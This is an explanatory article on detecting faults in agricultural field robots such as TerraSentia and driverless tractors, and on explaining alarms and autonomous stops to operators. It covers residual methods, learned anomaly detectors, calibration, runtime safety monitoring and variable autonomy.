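# Explaining fault detection and autonomous decisions to the operators of agricultural robots

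## What an operator needs to know when a field robot stops

Agricultural robots do farm work, such as planting, weeding, spraying or measuring crops, without a driver. Some are full-size tractors with a computer and sensors added, and others are small enough to carry. Each still has an operator who supervises it and decides what happens after an alarm. The operator may be at the edge of the field or in another state. Fault detection means noticing that something on the robot has gone wrong. An explanation is information for a person about why the robot raised an alarm, stopped, continued or asked for help.

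In *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments*, Ji, Vuppala and colleagues (2020) worked with TerraSentia, a small robot that drives under the leaves between rows of maize. It weighs 15 kilograms and is 31 centimetres wide, which leaves about 25 centimetres on each side in an 80-centimetre lane. If the robot stops halfway down a row, an operator in the farmhouse sees a dot on a map stop moving. The operator then needs to know whether anything is wrong with the robot, what made it stop, whether it is safe to restart, and whether somebody has to go out to it.

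An operator needs to know why a robot stopped to decide whether to restart it and whether to walk out to it. Ji and colleagues collected data in maize and sorghum fields between August and October 2019 and labelled it by what was happening to the robot: normal travel, a collision with the crop row, an obstacle the robot could not cross, or an obstacle it could cross with more force. After a collision, the robot can reverse and plan a new path. If a fallen stem is in the way, the motors may need only more torque, but for a rooted weed or a large fallen plant, the robot has to call for help. The stem and the weed need different responses, but from a distance the operator sees only a stationary robot with vegetation in front of it.

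### Fault, failure and anomaly

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part of the robot, its sensors, its software or its tool. A locked wheel is a fault even if the robot can still drag it to the end of the row. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) treats faults in self-driving cars the same way, defining a fault as a state of the system and a failure as an event in which the system can no longer perform its function.

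A failure is the robot's inability to continue its task as specified, whatever the cause. A TerraSentia robot pinned against fallen plants has failed, even if all its parts work. Anomaly is a broader term for behaviour or readings that differ from normal operation, whether or not they signal a problem. Leaves covering the camera produce an anomaly because they block its view, but the camera still works and the robot may be exactly where it should be. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 drone flight logs, note more generally that many anomalies never end in failure. Confusing the two is a problem in crop rows because, according to *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023), detectors tend to raise false alarms when something blocks a sensor.

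Researchers define "fault" and "failure" differently. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) defines a fault as anything that puts the system into an error state, such as poor lighting that disrupts face recognition. By that definition, the fallen maize would also be a fault. Kabaoglu and Sariel reserve "failure" for a permanent loss of function, which would exclude a robot that someone can free in a minute. On a farm, the narrower sense of "fault" and the broader sense of "failure" are more useful because they distinguish a robot that needs repair from one that needs someone to pull out a stalk.

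One problem can also lead to another. If leaves hide a fallen plant, the robot can drive into it and get stuck, and the motor can overheat from pushing. An operator who checks the screen only then sees that the motor is hot, but not why. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that the link between symptom and cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists. On the maize robot, for example, the wheel-speed sensor reads zero both when a wheel has seized and when a plant is holding it still. Extra torque might free a robot caught on a plant, but it might damage one with a seized wheel.

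### Driverless machines in late 2026

TerraSentia is a research robot. The driverless machines that farmers buy are mostly ordinary tractors with a kit added, and do a fairly narrow set of jobs. Quint Pottinger, who farms in New Haven, Kentucky, is the best-documented user. Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, described his spring routine: a text message at about 5.30 am to wake the tractor's computer, a look through the cameras, a start by six, and then planting until around midnight. KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, a television report on the same farm, said that planting 840 acres of maize took ten and a half days. A person still drives the combine at harvest.

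Morgan called Pottinger the first farmer in the United States to plant a whole crop this way. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* calls him the first only in Kentucky and, citing the state's agriculture department, puts him among fewer than 50 farms nationwide. Driverless planting is rare by either account, but other driverless jobs are more established. Miller (2026), in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm*, reported that Sabanto, which makes Pottinger's kit, supports 200 to 300 of the kits in the United States, Canada and Australia, where they are used to till, seed and mow. Since July, according to Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026), tractors with the kit have also been able to pull a tool that identifies individual plants and weeds and applies inputs only where they are needed.

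Large manufacturers offer something similar for tillage. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) described an Agco kit that plans and carries out a simple field task with little human input, and John Deere advertises tillage tractors that a farmer can monitor by phone. Orchard machines are at an earlier stage. *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kubota and its partner Agtonomy were still working towards a commercial product for spraying, mowing and cultivation.

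These products are supervised in much the same way, with cameras and obstacle sensors on the tractor and alerts sent to the farmer's phone or tablet. In AgWeb's promotional account, *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, a tractor with Agco's kit stops when it senses an object in its path, and the farmer gets an alert and can override the stop. The override matters because somebody far from the field has to judge whether the object is real. How often a tractor stops unexpectedly is more important to its operator than the acreage, but neither Miller nor KET reported how often Pottinger's tractor did so, or why.

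Fully driverless farms are not close. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) covers an industry study in which Hexagon forecasts hybrid machines that the farmer drives to the field and then switches to autonomous operation. Hexagon's caution carries some weight because it supplies the positioning equipment that guides some of these machines. It also lists poor mobile coverage among the obstacles and wants machines to keep working safely when the connection drops. If a machine stops while disconnected, an alert explaining why may not reach the operator.

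### Who gets the explanation

Pottinger, a farmer, supervises his tractor from an iPad. He told Miller that when an alert arrives, he can fix the problem remotely, let planting continue if the problem is small, or send the tractor to a set place, perhaps where the seed is, for someone to check it in person. He can also change seed rate and planting depth from the screen, as he could from the cab. To choose the right response, he needs to know what kind of problem he has. He hoped to check on the tractor only about every six hours, so he may not know what it was doing before an alert.

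A remote supervisor watches several machines and may never have seen the farm. Carbon Robotics, which makes a kit for driverless tractors, runs a control centre in Richland, Washington. Trained operators there monitor tractors on distant farms and can take control of them, according to GeekWire's *Carbon Robotics unveils AutoTractor, a self-driving platform to boost productivity on farms*. They know the machine better than most farmers do, but they cannot pull a stalk out of an axle and do not know which corner of the field floods. They need an explanation that describes the place well enough for them to decide whether to drive the tractor out of trouble or call the farmer.

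Someone working in the next row, by contrast, can see the robot but has no screen. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that people in this position often have to infer the cause from the robot's behaviour alone. That is hard when the robot is stationary, because it may have broken down or be about to move. Science Norway's *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, an opinion piece from the Norwegian university that developed the Thorvald farm robot, argues that people near a robot should never have to guess its next move to stay safe. So this worker first needs to know whether the robot will stay still. Once they know it will, they can look underneath, clear the leaves and tell the operator what they found, which is often the quickest way to learn the cause.

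The technician comes later and needs the most detail: which part is affected, what the readings were in the minutes before the stop, and what anyone has tried since. Before setting out, it also helps to know whether the failure can be repaired with the tools that travel with the robot or needs a workshop, a distinction Honig and Oron-Gilad take from earlier work on ground robots. They add that support becomes expensive when users cannot tell a technical defect from their own misuse of the machine.

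### Why a learned detector is hard to read

An alarm is easy to explain when it comes from a rule that a programmer wrote. If the rule cuts the power when motor current stays above a limit for two seconds, then the rule is the reason for the stop, and the operator can compare the reading with the limit. Many newer detectors contain no such rule and learn from examples instead. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs match labels that people have attached to past data.

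Ji and colleagues' detector for TerraSentia is small. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to the robot's surroundings in 1,080 directions, and a first network compresses those distances into two numbers. The software adds the speeds of the left and right wheels and four average distances taken over fixed angles. A second network turns these eight numbers into a probability for each of the four labels. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but neither of the two learned numbers is a distance, a speed or a plant, and no line in the program explains why the output is "untraversable obstacle". Ji and colleagues call what the network learned interpretable, and two numbers are easy to plot. A plot helps an engineer who can compare it with past runs, but it does little for a farmer whose robot has stopped.

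None of the four labels stands for a broken part, because Ji and colleagues set out to detect trouble that comes from the surroundings. The system would still have to assign one of the four to a locked wheel. If it classified the fault as an obstacle that the robot can cross, the matching remedy would be more torque. The operator would read a confident statement about a stone or a stem and could not tell that the true cause was not among the labels. According to the Science Norway piece, learned models in general can give wrong answers with high confidence, and they can get worse when the weather, the light or the crop changes.

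A label alone therefore explains little. A better explanation for the halted robot might be that both wheels stopped turning while the distances ahead fell, that this pattern resembles earlier stops at fallen plants, and that leaves are blocking the camera, so no picture confirms it. This tells the operator what the alarm is based on and where it could be wrong. A live camera view may settle the matter faster, but it doesn't show the software's reasons. An explanation can also be right about the field but wrong about what triggered the alarm. There may be a fallen plant ahead even though the alarm came from mud on the lidar, and an operator who accepts "Fallen plant ahead" as the explanation will expect the detector to work next time. According to AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Robbie Cato*, which outlines a University of Lincoln doctoral project on explainable farm robots, operators most need explanations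 when the robot is not behaving as they expect and someone has to recover it.

### Trust that fits the robot

An explanation should help the operator trust the robot as much as its abilities justify, not simply trust it more. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of research from fields such as aviation, shipping and process control, gives designers the same advice: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine that is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, left a faulty navigation system alone while the ship drifted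 off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject a machine that works, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

Lee and See also want trust to follow differences in the machine's reliability, between functions and from one moment to the next, rather than stay at an average level. An operator of the maize robot would then rely on its steering but doubt its obstacle alarms late in the season, when leaves hang across the lane, or trust it on firm ground and watch it after rain. Three kinds of information support this: the machine's record, such as how many of its stops in this field had a real cause; how it works, meaning which readings led to the alarm; and what its designers built it for. An operator who knew that the detector covers obstacles and not broken parts would be much harder to mislead about a locked wheel.

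In the studies reviewed, people who had other tasks tended to miss the failures of reliable automation, though they caught nearly all of them when watching was their only task. Experiments with experienced pilots and infrequent faults gave the same result. Pottinger likewise plans to do other work while the tractor plants. The review also found that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A robot that occasionally stops for leaves without explaining why may therefore lose its operator's trust faster than one with a known blind spot. None of this evidence comes from farms, and the automation studied was simpler. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice because people can understand it, an option also open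 to anyone building a detector for a field robot.

### From sensor reading to response

When a field robot halts, events follow a fixed order. The lidar returns short distances and the wheel sensors return zero. A runtime monitor, software that checks the robot during operation, compares these readings with normal travel and detects an anomaly. The robot then decides whether to push on, back up, wait or call for help. That decision depends on its operating limits, which are the conditions of terrain, weather, crop, sensing and people nearby within which it may act alone. The software assembles and sends an explanation only after this decision, and the operator responds by restarting the robot, steering it remotely or walking out to it.

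An error in this chain affects every later step. If a leaf over the lidar produces the short distances, the detection, the decision and the message are all based on false readings. The operator is the last one who can catch the error, and can do so only if the message includes the readings behind the alarm. A message that reports only a fallen plant would send the operator on a long walk to a clear row, and the operator may well override the next alarm, even if a plant really has fallen.

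## Detecting a fault before it does damage

If software detects a locked wheel within a second, it can cut the power before the motor overheats. If it detects a fallen plant a metre ahead, the robot may avoid hitting it. Engineers have tried three approaches on agricultural robots. The software can compare sensor readings with the predictions of a physical model, sort the readings into known types of trouble, or estimate where along the planned path the robot will fail. Physical models mostly catch faults in the robot itself, while the learned detectors for TerraSentia, the small maize robot, catch trouble in the crop row. A robot that works alone for hours would therefore need both.

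### Comparing readings with a physical model

A physical model is a set of equations that predicts the robot's motion from its commands. For instance, when the controller commands the left and right wheels to turn at the same speed, the model predicts a straight line. The software subtracts each prediction from the matching measurement, and the difference is the residual. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy and soil is uneven, so the software should raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold.

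Suppose the model predicts 0.60 metres per second, the robot measures 0.45, and residuals in normal driving have a standard deviation of 0.05. The residual is three standard deviations from zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, a healthy robot produces a residual at least this large in about 0.27% of readings. At ten readings per second, an alarm set at this threshold would go off falsely about every 37 seconds. Designers therefore wait for several high residuals in a row, or add them up over a short window, although this delays the alarm. They can check speed and turning rate together using the Mahalanobis distance, √(rᵀS⁻¹r). In this formula, r is the list of residuals, and S is a matrix of how much each one normally varies and how much they vary together.

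The pattern of residuals can also point to the cause. A locked wheel on the right slows the robot and drags it to the right. An engineer can write one model for normal driving and one for each locked wheel, run them side by side, and see which fits the measurements best. The alarm can then show which wheel is suspected, and an operator can check this against the speed and heading on the screen. This works only for faults that someone has modelled, and each extra model uses computing power. Ji and colleagues add that it is unclear how well such methods extend to problems caused by the robot's surroundings. A plant caught on the right side could drag the robot round much as a locked wheel does.

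Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 195 publications on farm and related machinery in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis and Intelligent Operations and Maintenance* and concluded that a single fixed threshold cannot reliably distinguish damage from normal changes in load. They cite measurements from a ploughing tractor in which slowing down lasted only 1.5 seconds but produced the largest load amplitude of any stage. A threshold suited to steady ploughing could therefore raise an alarm every time the tractor slowed. They favour identifying the stage of work first, then comparing readings only with normal ones from the same stage.

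In *Improving fault detection and isolation in agricultural robotics*, Tricot, Almasri and Lenain (2024) describe S2D2R, a system for farm robots that combines a hybrid diagnostic method with a module that informs an operator, who can then resolve the problem. They tested diagnosis with Kalman filters, which correct a model's estimate each time a new reading arrives, and with deep learning. They evaluated locked wheels in real conditions, but faults in satellite positioning and in the inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, only in simulation. The wheel results therefore carry more weight, because a real positioning receiver beside a line of trees can fail in ways that the simulation's programmer did not include.

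In an earlier paper on locked wheels, *Parameter estimation based-FDI method enhancement with mixed particle filter*, the same team (Almasri, Tricot and Lenain, 2020) used a method that keeps many guesses about the robot's state and favours those that fit the readings. The method outperformed two alternatives in simulation and on a real robot.

Newer residual methods use a model learned from data instead of one written by hand. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) did this for a robotic crane in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, using only cameras to measure its motion. One network estimates the crane's mechanical properties, such as the strength of each motor, from its recent movement. Another predicts its next position. A change in the estimated properties suggests a weakening motor, while a large prediction error suggests something the model does not cover,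 such as a blow to the load.

Beddow and colleagues tested AWARE on 240 runs of a crane: 80 normal, 40 with a collision, and 120 in which one motor ran at 75, 50, 25 or 0% of its normal speed. With the noisy camera readings, AWARE did 26% better than the best alternative at recognising anomalies. For motor faults within the range covered by its training, it identified the right motor in 88% of cases, which a technician could use before setting out. However, the crane was an easier subject than a farm robot in one respect, because they excluded any run in which something blocked a sensor, and leaves in a maize row do that constantly.

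### Sorting trouble into types

A residual shows that the robot is not moving as it should, but it often doesn't show how to respond. The detector that Ji and colleagues built for TerraSentia in 2020 is a supervised variational autoencoder that assigns each set of readings to one of four types, each with its own response. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder network trained to rebuild the input from them. "Variational" means that the encoder gives each number as a mean and a variance, and "supervised" means that training also uses labels supplied by people.

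The software cuts off the lidar distances at 1.8 metres, and the encoder reduces them to two numbers. A classifier combines these with the wheel speeds and the average distances ahead. Training adjusts all the networks together to make this loss as small as possible, added up over the labelled examples:

L = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − α log q(y | x, w)

Here x is the lidar scan, z the two numbers, w the wheel speeds and average distances, and y the correct label. The left-hand term grows when the decoder rebuilds the scan badly, the middle term when the two numbers stray from a standard bell curve, and the right-hand term when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The weight α is a tenth of the number of training examples, and raising it did not reliably improve the classification. Ji and colleagues argue that rebuilding the scan forces the encoder to learn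 the overall shape of the row, which helps with new scenes.

The researchers used the decoder, which the robot does not need in the field, to see what the two numbers represented. Changing one made the open space ahead grow or shrink, and changing the other swung the crop rows from right to left. The rebuilt scans were off by an average of 39 centimetres per point, about half the width of the lane, so the numbers preserve the outline of a scene but little detail.

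The results below come from test runs that Ji and colleagues kept out of training, averaged over ten trained versions.

| Label | Response | Labelled correctly | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal travel | Keep driving | 98.9% | Row collision, 0.6% |
| Row collision | Reverse and plan a new path | 82.2% | Untraversable obstacle, 11.9% |
| Untraversable obstacle | Call for help | 58.5% | Traversable obstacle, 20.9% |
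| Traversable obstacle | Apply more torque | 88.4% | Row collision, 11.5% |

The detector rarely misses an anomaly altogether. It labelled about 1% of untraversable obstacles as normal travel and almost none of the other anomalies, whereas a plain network without the encoder labelled about a quarter of each kind as normal. The detector is less accurate at identifying the type of anomaly, and it is weakest on untraversable obstacles, the only type that needs a person. It misclassifies about four in ten of them as types for which the matching response is to reverse or push harder. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because these obstacles vary most in shape and size and the training data held too few of them.

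The paper also proposes a workaround in which the robot treats both kinds of obstacle alike, pushing first and calling for help if it does not move. Treating them alike raises the share of correctly labelled obstacles to 84.5%. According to the paper, pushing does not damage the plants as long as the label is not "row collision". But the detector labels about 18% of actual row collisions as obstacles, and in those cases the robot would push into the crop.

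A locked wheel has no label here. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes one way to handle missing labels on a robot that reads industrial gauges. The method combines a classifier for known failures with a test for observations unlike anything in training. The test predicts what the robot should observe and measures the error. It sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which typically means scoring normal runs and choosing a limit that only a small share of them, perhaps 5%, would exceed. Both parts are needed, because someone who knows only that a problem is new does not know what to do next. On the maize robot, a similar test might replace a false report of a stone with "unknown problem", so that the robot would at least not send more current to a seized motor.

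### Predicting failure from the planned path

By the time a classifier recognises a collision, the robot has already hit something. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAAD, a network designed to warn earlier. PAAD takes a camera image, a lidar scan and the controller's planned path, which the software draws as a line on a blank image from the camera's point of view. PAAD then estimates the probability of failure at ten points along the line, 0.2 metres apart.

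Drawing the path was important. Three competing networks received the planned speeds and turns as numbers, which vary a lot on rough ground. When the researchers changed the planned motion but kept the picture the same, PAAD's predictions changed with the path. The other networks' predictions hardly changed, so they depended almost entirely on the picture.

The network also weighs the camera against the lidar, so that when a leaf covers one, it relies mostly on the other. PAAD reached an F1 score of 0.645 with both sensors, 0.570 with the camera alone and 0.524 with the lidar alone. The best competing method scored 0.575. The F1 score combines precision, P, the share of predicted failures that are real, with recall, R, the share of real failures that the network predicts: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If PAAD's precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.645 would mean that about a third of its predicted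 failures were false and that it missed about a third of the real ones.

The data came from 4.1 kilometres of driving in maize in September and October 2020, with separate days for training and testing. Whenever the robot could no longer follow the row, a person switched off the autonomy and put it back in the middle, and this intervention was recorded as a failure. Collecting these labels took no extra work, but they do not include causes. PAAD can therefore predict where the robot will fail, but not whether the cause will be a weed, a gap in the row or a steering error. To identify the cause, an operator needs to see the camera picture or which sensor readings contributed to the alarm.

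To turn ten probabilities into one alarm, the software computes a discounted anomaly score:

s = β(y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + … + γ⁹y₉)

Each y is the probability of failure at one point, starting with the nearest. The discount γ gives distant points less weight because predictions about them are less certain, and β scales the weights so that they add up to one. With a γ of 0.9, for example, the nearest point would carry 15% of the weight and the farthest 6%. PAAD computes ten scores per second and raises an alarm when three in a row exceed 0.5.

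### How many alarms are real

Ji and colleagues then ran PAAD on recordings of another 1.3 kilometres, played back as if the robot were driving. A different navigation program had steered the robot, using the camera instead of the lidar. In 750 metres of ordinary field, people had intervened three times. PAAD detected all three anomalies and raised one false alarm. In 550 metres of dense weeds, people had intervened eight times, and PAAD detected seven anomalies and raised eight false alarms.

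In the ordinary field, three of four alarms (75%) were real, compared with seven of fifteen (47%) in the weedy field. The detector missed little in either field, but an operator in the weedy one would find nothing wrong after more than half of the alarms. Per metre, real trouble was nearly four times as frequent in the weedy field, and false alarms were eleven times as frequent. The fifteen alarms there came in 550 metres, so at the robot's usual speed of 0.6 metres per second, the operator would get about one a minute, compared with one every five minutes in the ordinary field.

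The numbers are so small that one more false alarm in the ordinary field would have lowered the 75% figure to 60%. Because the robot was not driving, nobody knows whether stopping at the ten real alarms would have prevented the damage.

The simple rule used for comparison was easy for an operator to understand, but it missed most of the anomalies. It declared an anomaly when objects within 0.3 metres blocked 85% of the lidar's forward view. It caught two of the three anomalies in the ordinary field, with ten false alarms, and two of the eight in the weeds, with more than 40 false alarms. One of the rival networks caught all eight in the weeds, also with more than 40 false alarms. A higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss more failures, and the right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

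Results could be worse later in the season. *LeCropFollow* (2026) tested navigation programs for robots that drive under the leaves and found that all of them did worse in late-season maize than in their original reports, because of rough ground and leaves across the sensors. In twelve runs after harvest, the paper's own program averaged 4.8 collisions, and its longest collision-free stretch averaged 28 metres. A detector tuned in an easier field would encounter more real problems in these conditions and probably raise more false alarms.

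### Three seconds at most

PAAD looks 1.8 metres ahead, a distance the robot covers in three seconds at 0.6 metres per second. Confirming an alarm takes three scores a tenth of a second apart. The robot moves 12 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds between the first score and the last, which leaves at most 2.8 seconds.

The scoring rule can delay the alarm much more. Suppose the network assigns a failure probability of 0 to every point before a collision and 1 to every point from there on. Even without a discount, the score passes 0.5 only once six of the ten points have a probability of 1. The collision is then no more than 0.8 metres, or 1.3 seconds, away. With a discount of 0.9, it is 0.6 metres, or one second, away, and 0.8 seconds are left after confirmation. The alarm can come earlier if the probabilities rise gradually as the robot approaches. But a confident prediction of failure at the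 far end of the path does not trigger an alarm by itself.

No operator, even one at the edge of the field, can read a message, look at a camera view and decide in that time. The robot has to slow down or stop by itself, and the operator gets the explanation afterwards. Faster machines have even less time. At 8 kilometres per hour, a tractor would cover the same 1.8 metres in 0.8 seconds, so it would need to look much farther ahead, where its predictions would be less certain.

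A robot could also use such predictions to choose a safer path before any alarm is raised. According to *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), nobody had used the farm detectors directly for navigation, because evaluating many candidate paths takes too much computing. The paper also warns about detectors that flag whatever looks unfamiliar, since new ground is often safe to drive on.

### When leaves cover every sensor

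PAAD assesses each moment separately. When leaves cover both the camera and the lidar, it has no useful information, and Ji and colleagues accept that false alarms are then unavoidable. Earlier readings could show that the row was clear a second ago. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduces ROAR, a network that carries a summary of recent readings from one moment to the next. ROAR also estimates whether leaves are covering each sensor and adjusts how it uses the summary accordingly.

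To train it, the researchers marked the moments in PAAD's data when something covered a sensor. They counted the lidar as covered when the median distance across its central 215 degrees fell below 0.3 metres. For the camera, they used sharpness and contrast, then corrected the results by hand because glare could make a usable picture look covered.

Over five training runs, ROAR's average F1 score was 0.639, a modest gain over the 0.604 for PAAD retrained on the same data. PAAD had scored 0.645 in its original test, so the gap between its two scores is larger than the gap between ROAR and the retrained PAAD. A version of ROAR that did not estimate whether the sensors were covered had a slightly higher average F1, 0.644, but the full version did better on a measure that does not depend on a single threshold.

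ROAR's contribution is clearest in individual scenes. In one, leaves briefly cover both sensors in a clear row, and PAAD predicts a failure while ROAR does not. When the researchers artificially blanked out both sensors for longer, ROAR's predicted probability of failure rose with time. This is sensible, because a robot that drives for two seconds with both sensors covered crosses 1.2 metres of ground it has not checked. But these are chosen examples, and they do not show how many false alarms ROAR would prevent over a day's work. The network's estimate of which sensors are covered would be useful to an operator, because it would help them tell an obstacle ahead from a blocked sensor.

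### What a stated probability is worth

All these detectors produce numbers between 0 and 1. Showing these numbers to the operator as percentages is safe only if they are calibrated, meaning that the predicted probability matches how often the event happens. When a calibrated detector gives a 90% chance of failure on a hundred occasions, the robot should fail on about 90 of them.

To check whether the stated probabilities match observed rates, engineers group the predictions by stated probability and plot each group's probability against the share of its predictions that came true, in what is called a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. If half of the predictions give a probability of 90% and come true 60% of the time, and the other half give 10% and come true 10% of the time, the error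 is 0.15. Zhang and colleagues recommend both checks on the grounds that a confident error is more dangerous than a hesitant one. In crop rows, the three methods compared with PAAD were overconfident in both their false alarms and their misses.

The detectors for TerraSentia need such a check because of how they were trained. Failures are rare, so the researchers thinned out the normal examples and repeated the anomalous ones. This helps a network recognize failures, but it also makes the network overestimate how likely they are. Only 7.7% of the examples in PAAD's original training data were anomalous. If the researchers had made the two kinds equally frequent, an output of 50% would correspond to a real chance of roughly 8%. The outputs can still rank situations by risk, but they need to be adjusted using driving data with a realistic failure rate before operators see them as percentages.

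One adjustment may not suit every field. Across PAAD's two test fields, 10 of 19 alarms (53%) were real. Showing that figure with each alarm would have understated the chance that an alarm was real in the ordinary field and overstated it in the weedy one. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on new machines, fields and seasons. Of the 195 publications they reviewed, 141 relied on simulation, laboratory benches, deliberately introduced faults or similar controlled data, and a probability calibrated on a test bench is a poor guide to faults in a working field. Only nine had evidence from several machines, sites or seasons, and four followed a method through to a repair and checked the result.

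Zhang and colleagues argue that a diagnostic system should lower its confidence and abstain when many readings are missing, a sensor has drifted, or the input falls outside its training data. It can then report "unknown" or list the causes that remain possible. They make an exception for strong physical evidence of a dangerous fault, which should go to a person for review even if the classifier gives the fault only a modest probability.

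If a wheel locked on the maize robot, such a system might report that the left wheels have stopped, that the space ahead is clear, and that no known type of obstacle fits. An operator can act on that, if only by sending someone with tools. But every "unknown" needs a person's attention. If the robot abstained whenever leaves covered both sensors, an operator with a weedy field could spend the day responding to alerts when the robot only had to wait a second for a clear view.

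## Deciding whether the robot may carry on alone

When PAAD, the network that predicts failures for the maize robot TerraSentia, estimates a 3% chance of collision, other software has to decide how the robot responds. The robot can continue, slow down, stop and wait, stop and ask the operator a question, or hand over control for the operator to steer it remotely. If a leaf is across the camera, waiting a second may be enough, but a locked wheel needs a person's attention. The robot should normally stop before it hands over control, because PAAD may give only a second's warning and the operator may be busy elsewhere.

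A sensible design has the software check first whether the robot is still within its operating limits, then whether a fixed safety rule forbids the next movement, and finally whether carrying on is worth the risk to the crop and the machine.

### Operating limits

The conditions for letting TerraSentia act alone might include rows at least 70 centimetres apart, no standing water, nobody in the row, and a clear view from the camera or the lidar within the past second.

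A farmer can check the row spacing once, before the season, but the software has to check the sensors many times a second. It could estimate whether leaves are covering them, as ROAR does. Soft ground is harder to detect in advance, because the robot may discover it only when its wheels slip, so somebody who knows where the field floods has to mark those places on the map beforehand.

A robot that stops at one of its limits may have nothing wrong with it. The operator needs to know which limit it reached, because the robot will stop again if it is restarted in the same conditions.

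### Safety rules checked during operation

Engineers can write some safety rules precisely enough for software to check. *Runtime verification* checks the robot's behaviour against such a rule while it works. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) presents it as a practical complement to proving in advance that a program can never break a rule, which is rarely feasible for a robot in an uncertain environment. However, runtime verification checks only the situations that actually occur. If the robot breaks a rule, the software can switch it to a recovery mode, such as a controlled stop. A technician can also run the same check on a recording afterwards.

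A rule that the robot must be stationary whenever a person is within two metres looks like this in logical notation:

G(d < 2 → v = 0)

G means "at all times", d is the distance in metres to the nearest detected person, and v is the robot's speed. When this rule stops the robot, the explanation is simply the rule and the readings for d and v.

A monitor that waits until a safety rule is broken acts too late. Suppose a tractor must stay at least two metres from people. It is moving at 8 kilometres per hour, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 1.1 metres before the brakes act and 1.2 metres while braking, 2.3 metres in all. If it starts reacting only when a person standing in front of it is two metres away, it hits them. To stop two metres away, it has to start reacting at 4.3 metres, or at 6.6 metres if the person is walking towards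 it at 1.4 metres per second.

Predictive monitoring does this calculation continuously. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes it from retrospective monitoring, which uses only past measurements. A predictive monitor also forecasts what the robot will do, using a model that engineers supply or software learns from data. According to the Science Norway piece, the group behind the Thorvald farm robot uses predictive monitoring to estimate whether the robot may soon be unable to follow a safety rule, so that it can act early.

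Early stops are harder to explain because no rule has yet been broken. If the person in the example stops walking as soon as the tractor reacts, the tractor comes to rest more than four metres away, and the operator may conclude that the alarm was false. The message should therefore include the forecast: the person was approaching, and without braking the tractor would still have been moving when they were within two metres. The forecast also depends on the accuracy of its model. If wet grass halved the braking in the example, the distance for a person standing still would grow from 4.3 to 5.6 metres, and a monitor that assumed dry ground would react too late.

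A monitor can also block commands. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) suggests extending earlier monitoring work by using predictions to prevent violations, so that an unsafe command never takes effect.

It is easy to write a rule that keeps a robot two metres from people, but some kinds of trouble, such as getting stuck, are hard to define in a rule. PAAD learned from moments when a person had to step in, without being given a definition of failure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* places monitors without formal rules in a separate group, and treats precise rules for complex robots as a goal for future research.

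Somebody also has to choose the rules for when a robot may carry on alone. In *Safe navigation for agricultural robots*, Kolås described how José Carlos Mayoral Baños did this for a Thorvald robot that cuts grass. He began with a risk assessment based on international safety standards, then wrote software that makes the robot slow down or stop when someone approaches. He tested it in simulation and in real conditions. Kolås reported that the robot became significantly safer, but gave no figures.

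### Variable autonomy on a weeding robot

Variable autonomy means people can change how much the robot decides for itself. Moraru, Zhivkov and colleagues (2023), in *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform*, proposed it for ARWAC, a robot weighing under 250 kilograms that cuts blackgrass out of cereal fields. Its mistakes matter more than those of a robot that sprays single weeds, because a misplaced blade can do far more damage to the crop. A drone photographs the field, software estimates how likely blackgrass is at each spot, and a planner works out the robot's sequence of actions.

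Under low-trust autonomy, the farmer writes the plan action by action. Under partial-trust autonomy, the robot proposes a plan, which the farmer can question, accept or reject. Under full-trust autonomy, the robot plans and weeds the chosen field without anyone's approval. Farmers would start at the lowest level and move up as they got to know the robot on their own land.

At the middle level, the farmer can ask for a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for choosing one option over another. For example, the farmer might ask why the robot is going to weed the north end first. The planner can then make a second plan that starts at the south end and compare the two, perhaps finding that the second adds 400 metres of driving. The farmer gets this explanation while there is still time to change the plan.

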